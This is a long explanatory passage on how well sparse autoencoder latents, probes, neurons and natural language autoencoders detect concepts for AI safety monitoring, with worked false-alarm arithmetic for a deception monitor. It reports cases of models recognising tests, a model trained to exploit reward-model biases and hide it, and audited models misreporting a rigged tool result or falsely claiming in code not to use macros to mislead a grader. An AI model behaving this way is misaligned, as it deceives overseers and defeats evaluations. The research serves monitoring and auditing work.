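A latent only has to predict a concept to work as a detector, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the latent is faithful. A faithful latent can also be a poor detector, for example because absorption lowers its recall.

Researchers usually compare dictionary features with a linear probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute to train and needs no dictionary. They hoped that SAEs would do better when labeled examples are few or unrepresentative. If each latent matches one concept, a probe that uses a few latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses every number in the activation.

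### Sparse probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionary features as detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or a tweet is happy. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the ordinary probes worked best. Every probe used the activation at the last token of the text.

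The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents and an L1 penalty, a sparse probing method much like SAEBench's. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including ordinary logistic regression, trained on the raw activations. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will often beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner without the test answers would, and then measured that method on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, and took the difference in test scores as the SAEs' contribution.

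| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Positives from 5% to 95% | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels randomly flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Language, names or difficulty of the texts | Often worse |

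With ample data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. In the harder conditions, it chose one for up to 40. SAE probes therefore looked best on the validation data fairly often, but this advantage didn't carry over to the test data. For the last two rows, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

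The test with shifted data is the most relevant to safety, because a monitor will receive inputs that its designers did not collect. It covered eight tasks, with 300 test examples each. The researchers changed the language of the texts in some tasks, and in others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

Latent labels helped explain some of the failures. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The eight latents chosen for it included one labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another, "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", which presumably correlated with the answer by chance. A language model ranked the eight labels by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lower-ranked latents. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for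 a task about logical entailment. For a task about identifying politicians, all eight latents seemed necessary.

An ordinary probe can't be pruned this way, because nobody has labels for the individual numbers in an activation. But pruning improved detectors in only two of the three tasks tried, and those detectors had initially performed worse than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had also hoped that SAEs would help find mislabeled data, spot spurious correlations and combine information from many tokens, but they got similar results in each case from simple methods without an SAE.

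Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks, even though newer SAE designs have improved that loss. SAEBench's scores suggest a similar problem.

These results show that the activations contained the information and that a few latents captured it less well than a linear probe did. They don't show whether the latents are faithful, because a probe can do better by adding up many weak correlations that the model doesn't use, as with the direction v in the invented model.

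### Harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They studied how well detectors generalize to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The training data contained some jailbreaks, and the hardest test used new ones.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* describes the hope that a sparse probe would pick up fewer spurious correlations than an ordinary probe. For example, if most harmful prompts in the training data ask the model to play a role, an ordinary probe might learn to detect role-play and miss a harmful prompt disguised as a translation exercise. A probe that relied on a latent for harmful requests would catch harmful prompts of both kinds.

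Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. The team had already noted that latents with convincing labels often fail to fire on examples that fit those labels, which would hurt a probe that uses only a few latents. They became less confident that interpretable latents make a probe generalize better.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, so this task was unlikely to show any advantage for SAEs. However, safety monitors have to detect concepts like harmful intent, and a method that does this worse than a simple linear probe is hard to justify as a detector. Partly because of this result, the DeepMind team reduced its fundamental SAE research.

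### Discovering concepts or detecting them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results come from one kind of task. In detection, the researcher names the concept first, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", and can build a detector in many ways from that name and some labeled examples. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes some headlines more popular than others, and an SAE provides a long list of candidates that nobody had to think of in advance.

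They accordingly class the earlier results on the 113 probing tasks and AxBench as negative evidence. AxBench is a benchmark with 500 named concepts and synthetic texts that do or don't contain each one. Four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected its concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and finetuning were also better than SAEs at making a model's answers include a concept. They class two kinds of discovery as positive evidence: finding concepts that predict some property of a set of texts, and finding the concepts that a language model represents while it writes a poem or adds two numbers.

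They attribute the poor detection results to a reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. This loss does limit what any probe could achieve with unlimited data, but it doesn't explain the results with scarce data, where discarding irrelevant information ought to help. The dictionary has to discard the right information, and it is trained without any information about which concepts a later user will want to detect.

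Discoveries about data and discoveries about a model need different evidence. To find out what makes headlines popular, a researcher can train an SAE on text embeddings, pick latents that predict engagement, and test the resulting ideas on new headlines. These latents only have to be predictive, because the research is about the headlines. The study of poems and addition is about how the model works, so it requires faithful latents and follow-up interventions. A latent that merely tracks rhyme, for example, would give a wrong account of how the model plans a line.

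### Monitoring the topic of a response

Some later results are exceptions to the rule that SAEs don't help with known concepts. In a survey of earlier work, *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) mentions a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE latents outperformed raw activations at safety classification. It also describes a system at the Japanese company Rakuten that detects personal data in real traffic. The system's SAE probes, trained on synthetic data, transferred to real data better than other kinds of probe.

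Mallagundla and Patel tested that rule directly in their own study, from November 2026. The task was to label each token of a model's response with one of seven topics, such as legal, financial or healthcare, while the model was still writing. A company could use these labels to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

They generated 10,000 synthetic conversations, most of which change topic partway through, and ran them through Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. At each of ten layers, they kept the 150 latents whose average values differed most between topics, relative to their variation within a topic. They then trained a small neural network to label each token from these 1,500 values. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the raw activations from the same layers. The table shows the results for the larger model, with F1 scores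 averaged over the seven topics.

| Network | F1, SAE latents | F1, raw activations | Parameters, SAE latents | Parameters, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

The SAE is not needed for accuracy. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that its benefit is a smaller detector whose inputs people can inspect. The reduction in size is less than the table shows, because the table leaves out the parameters needed to compute the 1,500 latents, which by their count number 3.84 million for this model. With these included, the recurrent network has 5.9 million parameters, still far fewer than the 20.7 million without the SAE, but the convolutional network has 7.4 million, compared with 9.7 million without it. They also did not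 test another way of compressing the raw activations to 1,500 numbers, so it is unclear whether the reduction requires an SAE.

Selecting the latents with the largest total activation, without using the topic labels, lowered the recurrent network's F1 score from 96.4% to 87.4%. A good SAE detector therefore depended on labeled data, as an ordinary probe does.

The shift in this study was from conversations written by another model to responses that Gemma wrote itself. Gemma's responses had no token-level labels, so the researchers measured the share of tokens that the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about. The share was 90–98% with latents chosen by topic, and raw activations did about as well in most cases. This measure can't show whether the detector detects a change of topic at the right moment.

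A further test inserted jokes and small talk, which belonged to none of the seven topics. The detectors had to choose a topic anyway, so only a drop in confidence could signal that the text was off-topic. Confidence fell on the inserted text for most combinations of network and latents. However, a convolutional network that read each token's strongest latents was about as confident on the jokes as on real topics, even though it was one of the most accurate detectors, with an F1 score of 97%.

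All of these tests measure when the latents fire. Nobody edited the latents to see whether Gemma uses them to stay on a topic. That may not matter for a topic monitor, but it would for a company that wanted to steer the same latents to keep the assistant on topic.

### Detectors that need no dictionary

Mallagundla and Patel also list monitors that read activations without an SAE. Researchers have trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks, strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating) and high-stakes conversations. Some of these probes generalized from synthetic training data to real conversations. Using a linear probe doesn't solve the faithfulness problem, since a deception probe can read a direction that merely accompanies deception. But researchers claim less for a probe than for an SAE feature, because a probe is only meant to detect the concept it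 was trained on.

Neurons are another option, and they need no training or labeled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested them on harmful text. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each one most, automated descriptions of it, and an estimate of what it adds to the model's output.

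The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The SAE studies also found that classifiers trained on labeled data did better than ready-made units. This suggests that SAE latents are weak detectors not only because of how dictionaries work. Any unit chosen by its description will miss some of what a classifier can learn from examples.

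Neurons have one advantage as evidence about the model, because the model's own weights determine the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that adding these vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did, which supports the editing claim. But the detection scores don't show that later layers depend on the neuron in the cases it flags.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviors that nobody had described beforehand. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors such as backdoors (responses to a secret trigger). The comparison is harder with SAEs because the two models might need different dictionaries.

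### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with written text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes

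E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, but the verbalizer can't because it outputs separate words. The researchers therefore trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller error. Before that, they had trained both models on summaries of text, which gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4 and kept the descriptions readable. Further training raised the explained variance to 0.6–0.8.

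Like an SAE's objective, this one does not account for what later layers use. In the invented model, a verbalizer that could report on only one of u and v would learn to report on v, which the model does not use.

NLAs add a further problem because the verbalizer is a language model. Unlike an SAE's simple encoder, it might produce information that the activation doesn't contain. Some of its statements are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such statements against the texts and found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that statements that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable. Removing a true statement from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average. Checking statements against the text can catch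 errors about what the model has read, but not about what it is computing.

### Detecting that a model suspects a test

The main use of NLAs as detectors has been to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, generated NLA descriptions for them, and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation.

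The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 sets of evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. The open remarks took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed them.

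There are no known correct values to check these rates against, so the researchers changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. This is fairly good evidence that the detector responds to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show how much that awareness affects the model's behavior.

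Another experiment did test an effect on behavior. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description at one token of the formula, changing "reward" to "penalty". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of adding a random vector.

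The edit didn't involve the words "odd" or "even", so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which number it favored. This is stronger evidence than a successful detection, but it supports only the editing claim, and it has the same possible problems as steering with an SAE latent. The behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the company's public interface.

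### An audit in which the SAE did not help

If SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts, they should help an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this.

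An AI agent then had to find the cause. It succeeded only if it established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers gave the agent different combinations of tools, including an SAE and an NLA, both trained on generic text.

The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes and latents for some other individual biases, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier audit of such a model, agents succeeded with an SAE, but that SAE's training data included the documents about the invented study. A dictionary can therefore help auditors discover only concepts that appear often enough in its training data to have a latent. An auditor looking for an unknown problem can't easily ensure that the relevant concepts do.

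Agents with an NLA could find the cause even without access to the model's training data. The comparison with the SAE is not quite fair, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model and had already learned about the invented study. Some of its descriptions named the study directly, and these might have come partly from what it had already learned rather than from the activation it was describing.

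However, an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although its verbalizer presumably had the same memory. This suggests that the output depends on the content of the activation and not only on the verbalizer's memory. For the audit, it made little difference which of the two the information came from, since the agent still found the right cause. The source would matter for a claim that the model was thinking about the study when it added the chocolate.

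### Features in audits before release

Anthropic has used these methods to audit new models before release. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a possible instance of deception. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

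The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the problem, had a stronger estimated effect on the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

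In this case, dictionary features were used to check an explanation from another method. The check used gradients rather than edits, so the limits Guo and colleagues found for gradient estimates also apply.

A second, more worrying case comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to use macros, a programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The experiment with odd and even numbers followed up on this case, but used a different model and a much simpler task. Its results make hidden reasoning about rewards more plausible, but don't confirm the NLA's description of this particular act.

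Auditors have also intervened directly on evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misalignment in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model might have improved, or it might have recognized the tests, so Anthropic's researchers steered it to suppress evaluation awareness during the audit.

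They ran a similar test on Opus 4.6, steering at several strengths on nine alignment evaluations. In six, the model showed almost no sign of awareness of being tested even before steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the awareness the model expressed and the awareness the NLA detected. The researchers computed the steering vectors for Opus 4.6 from the difference in activations between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not, rather than taking them from a dictionary.

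### Changes of strategy at two laboratories

DeepMind's interpretability team took the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. Nanda and colleagues describe the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models toward "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by results. By this standard, a dictionary has to help with a task more than simpler methods do, and dictionaries had not done so when used to detect harmful intent.

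Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the year before the update, it turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not express and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes.

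One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more, which increases the need for monitors that read activations.

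These decisions are about where to spend effort, and they don't settle whether any particular latent is faithful. They do make that question more important in one respect, because investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey notes, and a merely predictive detector can't show that.

Work on dictionaries has continued alongside the new priorities. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included preliminary work by researchers in the company's fellows program on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

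## What a feature must show before a safety monitor relies on it

Suppose a company runs a coding agent for a million sessions a month. In about one session in 10,000, the agent lies about its work, for example by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. The company has a dictionary for the underlying model, and one latent is labeled "deception", mainly because of passages about con artists and false alibis. Before building a monitor on this latent, the company has to decide whether the latent only needs to predict lies or must also be faithful.

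### The argument that prediction is enough

The case for relying on prediction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A monitor is a classifier, which decides whether to flag each session.
2. The way to judge a classifier is by its errors on the relevant cases.
3. Therefore, a latent that makes few enough errors on those cases is good enough, whether or not the model uses it.

A monitor that only flags sessions is a classifier, but that description no longer fits once the company also treats a flag as an explanation of what the agent was doing.

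A detector can work well even if the activations it reads play no causal role in the behavior it detects. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, used probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed transcripts of agents running on Gemini. The probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979, although nothing in GLM's activations could have caused what Gemini did.

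Judging a classifier by its errors on relevant cases is also right in principle, but those cases are hard to collect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception and honesty they can confidently label. Results on easier examples can mislead. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly distinguished truthful answers from deception the model had been prompted to produce, but it barely detected spontaneous deception. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses from the larger model were spontaneous, so a detector that caught all the prompted lies and none of the spontaneous ones would have had a recall of 96%.

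The argument is valid, but the company can't confirm from such a test that its latent makes few errors on the lies that matter.

### The argument for a causal role

The opposing argument starts from this gap:

1. The cases that matter differ from the test data.
2. When the inputs change, correlations that are not tied to the model's own computation break first.
3. Therefore, a monitor should rely only on a latent with a causal role in the behavior.

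The results on spontaneous deception support the claim that the important cases differ from the test data. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying models' written reasoning, makes the theoretical point that even a detector that reads a model's internal state can rely on a spurious feature, and that its accuracy puts no limit on how badly it may do when that feature changes.

The claim that correlations break first is more doubtful. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used only likely causes of the outcome with predictors that used every available feature, on 16 tasks such as predicting whether a person has diabetes. The predictors that used every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on the original population and on a new one. Adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, also improved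 accuracy on new populations.

"Causal" here means causing the outcome in the world, not having a role inside a model, so the result applies to monitors only by analogy. But a latent could track a side effect of lying, as a symptom tracks an illness, and it could be a stable detector of lying even if no later layer uses it.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many non-causal features in these datasets happen to have a stable relationship with the outcome. They simulate what happens when the relationship changes:

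y = ax + s b·r + noise

Here x is a cause of the outcome y, r contains the non-causal features, and s sets how r relates to y. In the training data, s = 1. The predictor that uses every feature is better when s is also 1 in the test data, but the predictor that uses only x is better when s is −1.

A simple version shows how large the change has to be. Suppose there is one non-causal feature, a and b are both 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared errors are then

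all features: 1 + (1 − s)²
cause only: 1 + s²

The causal predictor's error is 2 at both s = 1 and s = −1, while the error of the predictor that relies on the correlation rises from 1 to 5. The two errors are equal at s = 1/2, so the causal predictor is better only when the correlation has lost more than half its strength.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence for the premise inside a language model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used interventions to find the variables the model relies on in five tasks. They then trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the activations, and changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos. The table averages their results over the five tasks and ten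 prompt changes.

| What the probe reads | AUC, original prompts | AUC, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables the model uses | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| The prompt's last token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background variables, outside the identified mechanism | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The probe on the model's own variables lost less accuracy than the last-token probe, which had started at almost the same level, although on two of the tasks the two probes scored nearly the same throughout. The background variables lost the least accuracy, but only because they had never predicted well. The most robust method copied a variable's value from the new prompt into prompts the model was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the output changed as it should. It was the best for eight of the ten changes.

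However, a feature with a causal role isn't always good for detection. Huang, Tao and colleagues also found representations in earlier layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes them just as easily when it gets the answer wrong. Similarly, an agent might use a variable for "what the user will believe" in both honest and dishonest reports. A latent for that variable would be faithful and would contribute to every lie, but a monitor couldn't use it to tell lies from honest reports. Absorption can also keep a latent from activating when the model is using the feature it represents.

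Training a model against a monitor can weaken either kind of detector, because penalties can change what the model reveals without ending the behavior. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this point about monitors of written reasoning.

A causal role is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. The monitor needs a stable relationship between the latent's firing and the behavior. A causal role is one reason to expect that stability, and successful detection on many kinds of changed data is another. How much the company needs to know about the latent's role depends on what it will claim based on the monitor's output.

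### The survey's grades of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE features. Each grade applies to a particular claim under stated conditions, so the same experiment can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A label that fits selected examples | The label predicts firing on new positives and negatives | It also survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar features |
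| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
| Mechanistic role | Features firing together, or uncontrolled edits | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
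| Control | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Equally tuned alternatives, and measurements of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Matching the table to the uses of monitors requires some inference, because the table is not about monitors. The next table shows which requirements come from published criteria and which are inferred.

| Use of the monitor's output | Published requirements | Inferred requirements |
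|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm for review | Stronger evidence of prediction; a red team or other evidence of accuracy | Enough reviewers for the expected false alarms |
| Declare a behavior absent | Evidence from inside the model that others can check | A limit on the miss rate for each kind of case; evidence that the behavior can't occur while the latent is silent |
| Explain an action | Stronger evidence of description and mechanistic role | Tests on the action in question or very similar ones |
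| Stop a session or withdraw a model | Stronger evidence of prediction | A false-alarm rate low enough for the cost of the action |
| Edit the latent | Stronger evidence of control | Tests at the strength and in the contexts of real use |

### Raising an alarm

A reviewer uses an alarm only to decide where to look, so the latent behind it doesn't have to be faithful. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes between using interpretability only to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment. In its outline, detection alone needs to be supported by a red team's attempts to defeat the detector or by other evidence that the detector is accurate.

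Suppose the "deception" latent catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest sessions. These are realistic figures for a good detector. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite linear probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at the same false-alarm rate. Of the company's million sessions a month, 100 contain a lie and 999,900 don't:

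- true alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are real: 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would read about 106 sessions for each lie they found. The monitor is still useful, because they would find 95% of the lies by reading 1% of the sessions. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 with no loss of recall.

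A high AUC is weak evidence of good performance at such low rates. The *AgentDecept* probe with an AUC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when its threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would flag about 40% of honest 50-turn sessions.

The company should set the latent's threshold before the final test. *Case Study* criticizes the common practice of deciding afterward what level of activation counts as "on". Its criteria also require specificity, so the test sessions in which the agent is honest should include fiction, sarcasm and hypotheticals. In some of them, it should write a game with characters who bluff.

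The next test compares the feature with a linear probe. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe and giving each method the same number of labels. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets up such a comparison for deception by training the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on SAE latents from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, with the same 1,000 training examples.

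Suppose the latent catches 285 of 300 new lies and the probe catches 294, each with a 1% false alarm rate. The company should use the probe for alarms. It could also keep the latent if the latent catches some of the six lies the probe misses. To test the pair fairly, the company would have to adjust both thresholds so that the two together still flag only 1% of honest sessions.

A text classifier is another necessary baseline, because the lie may be obvious from the transcript. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), probes detected steps in a model's reasoning about security flaws, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, the best activation probes flagged more steps of agents' sabotage than a language-model monitor did at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

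### Declaring a behavior absent

If the latent doesn't activate during a session, the chance that the session contains a lie falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000, assuming that lies in real use are like those in the test. Concluding that the agent never lies would require much more evidence.

That evidence includes an upper limit on the miss rate. The 3/N limit on the firing rate of a latent that never fires on N tokens also applies to misses. If the latent misses none of 300 independent lies, its miss rate is at most about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence.

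The company's latent would fail this test because, at 95% recall, it would miss about 15 of the 300. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also flag more honest sessions. If the monitor's scores for honest and dishonest sessions follow normal distributions of equal width, raising recall from 95% to 99% raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the examples came from. If the 300 lies are variations on ten scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent examples, and ten examples without a miss only put an upper limit of about 26% on the miss rate, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 5%. The test also doesn't measure how often the latent misses kinds of lie that were left out. If the latent misses 1% of the tested kinds and half of the untested kinds, and one lie in ten is of an untested kind, the overall miss rate is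 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

Testing the agent's behavior can't fill the gap, because a model that hides deception during a test leaves the same record as an honest one. Seth and Sankarapu therefore class behavioral evidence as insufficient for claims that deception is absent. They call for evidence from inside the model, but also say that interpretability isn't mature enough to establish such claims by itself. They describe a safety claim as "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. An example of the second problem is concluding that an agent never lied because its deception latent never fired.

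To support that step, the company would have to show that the agent can't lie while the latent is silent. It could hold the latent at zero and try to make the agent lie. A single lie would refute the claim, but failing to get one would be weaker evidence, because the attempts might have missed another way for the agent to lie. The certificate for a whole dictionary wouldn't help, since it limits the model's loss and not how many lies one latent misses.

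The company can defend the narrower claim that lies of the tested kinds occur in fewer than about three sessions per million, with 95% confidence, if recall really is 95% and reviewers correctly check every alarm from a million sessions and find no lies. *Case Study* includes this kind of honesty about scope in its criteria, and criticizes labels like "deception" because they usually imply more than the evidence covers.

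A claim about a whole model's risk draws on many more sources. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 examined nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, took six months, and used information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

### Explaining an action

Suppose the monitor flags a session in which the agent falsely reported that its tests had passed, and the company wants to write in its incident report that the agent was being deceptive. The latent must now be faithful and its label correct. Otherwise the report would explain the agent's behavior by a reason that played no part in it.

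Lee and colleagues give an example of how a label can be wrong even for a neuron with a causal role. Suppose every doctor in a dataset is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation masculine could then represent "doctor", which would reveal a bias, or "male", which would not. Telling the two apart requires data that include female doctors or men who are not doctors.

Likewise, if the agent in the company's data lies only after its tests fail, the latent could represent "deception" or "the tests failed". To find out which, the company needs sessions in which the agent honestly reports failed tests and sessions in which it lies about something else. If the latent fires on the honest reports and not on the other lies, the "deception" label is wrong, even if the latent detected every lie in the original data.

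*Case Study* asks researchers to decide in advance what results would refute a latent's label. For example, a deception label would be refuted if steering with the latent didn't increase deception. The absence of a similar latent in dictionaries trained from other random seeds would also count against the label, but this is weaker evidence because such dictionaries often disagree. On these criteria, *Case Study* places most SAE latents in the lowest tier, for features that someone has identified and labeled but not validated.

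The company also has to show that the agent used the variable the latent represents in this session. It can ablate the latent where the agent wrote the false report and see whether the report changes, using the controls for reconstruction error and dormant pathways described earlier. This kind of evidence can exist even when a detector provides no information beyond the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, the probes were no better than text classifiers, yet editing the activation along a probe's direction could change the model's answer.

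### Triggering an intervention

An alarm can trigger an action outside the model, such as stopping the session. The latent still only has to be predictive, but false alarms do more harm because nobody reviews them first. At the rates assumed above, automatic stopping would interrupt about 10,000 honest sessions a month to stop 95 dishonest ones. That might be acceptable if the agent only pauses for approval, but not if users lose their work.

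A feature must meet a much stricter standard if its firing can lead a company to withdraw the whole model. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use) that relies on "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Under this proposal, the company would roll back to a weaker model if these features fired more than a handful of times in real use. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the proposal, says that the proposal is not an official plan and that Grosse didn't consider any of the sketches fully successful.

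If "a handful" means five false alarms in a million sessions, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.0005%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 independent honest sessions without a false alarm. The "deception" latent, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would trigger a rollback almost immediately.

In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find and validate such features, since they should almost never fire in ordinary use. A deception feature might be learnable from harmless cases, such as role-playing a dishonest car salesman, and then fire when the model falsely says that code is safe, but that transfer would need testing. In a reply, someone involved in the sketch agrees that this is an open problem and suggests rules that combine features. For example, the alarm could sound only when the harmful-intent feature is active and a feature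 for a fictional character's thoughts is inactive. This might prevent false alarms when the company's agent writes dialogue for a game, but it could also miss a lie the agent tells during that task.

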